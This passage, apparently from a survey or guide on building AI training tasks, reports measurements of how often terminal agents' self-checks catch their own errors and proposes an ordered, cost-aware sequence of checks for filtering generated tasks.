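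A builder should therefore fix any error that the solver can repeat across tasks, even a rare one. But the evidence comes from a narrow range of models. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that trained a model, 44 used a Qwen model.

### Agents' own checks miss many errors

A proposer can test its own task before submitting it, and a solver can test its own solution. Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, measured how reliable such checks are. They ran ten agents three times on the 89 tasks of TerminalBench2.1, a benchmark of command-line work. For each run, they rebuilt the agent's first complete solution in a fresh environment, ran the official tests on it, and compared the result with that of the agent's own checks.

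The agents checked 99.5% of their complete solutions. When a check reported an error, the solution was wrong 92.7% of the time. But the checks caught only 61.4% of wrong solutions, and only 51.5% of the solutions that passed were correct. Two of the agents show how these figures can diverge:

| | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5.5 | Average of ten agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| First solutions that were correct | 12% | 49% | 32% |
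| Wrong solutions that the checks caught | 70% | 50% | 61% |
| Passed solutions that were correct | 30% | 64% | 52% |
| Caught errors that the agent repaired | 24% | 75% | 49% |

Qwen3.5-9B caught a larger share of its own errors than GPT-5.5 did, but the solutions it passed were much less likely to be correct because so few of its solutions were correct overall. Similarly, a filter that works well with a strong proposer may admit mostly bad tasks from a weak one. If a filter catches 61% of bad tasks and passes 90% of good ones, about 70% of the tasks it admits are good when half the proposals are good, but only about 20% are good when a tenth of the proposals are.

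These percentages contain some labelling error. Three language models identified the first complete solution and the outcome of the agent's checks. Their accuracy ranged from 77% to 87% on 20 runs whose labels people had corrected by hand. The agents were solving tasks, not writing them, so a proposer's checks may be more or less reliable. Even so, a proposer's own testing isn't enough reason to admit a task.

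### An order for the checks

The following order combines checks from the systems described so far, starting with the cheapest:

| Step | Check | What to log |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Scan the files for forbidden code, missing parts and duplicates | The rule that failed and the line or earlier task that matched |
| 2 | Run the code once in a sandbox | The full error, running time and software versions |
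| 3 | Run it again in new processes with different seeds | Every output and seed |
| 4 | Run the verifier on the reference solution and on one that does nothing | Both marks and the final state of the environment |
| 5 | Run the verifier on failure cases, mutants and alternative correct solutions | Each solution, the expected mark and the actual mark |
| 6 | Have the solver attempt the task several times | Every attempt and mark, the solve rate and the solver's version |
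| 7 | Have a different model solve the task or write its own answer key | Both answers and any disagreement |
| 8 | Have a person label a random sample | The label, the reason and the time taken |

Tasks that are supposed to leave the environment unchanged need an exception at step 4.

Cost alone does not always give the best order, since a cheap check that rejects almost nothing saves little. Suppose check A costs a and rejects a share r of tasks, while check B costs b and rejects a share s. If the checks reject tasks independently, running A first costs a + (1 − r)b per task on average, and running B first costs b + (1 − s)a. Running A first is cheaper when

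`a / r < b / s`

A one-second check that rejects 1% of tasks takes 100 seconds per rejected task, while a ten-second check that rejects half of them takes 20, so the ten-second check should run first. The scan for dangerous code must still come before any generated code runs, however long it takes per rejection.

The log should also keep the full text of every rejected task, the version of the filter and the name of the check the task failed. If an audit later finds a faulty check, the builder can correct it and rerun it on the tasks it rejected, without having the proposer write new ones.
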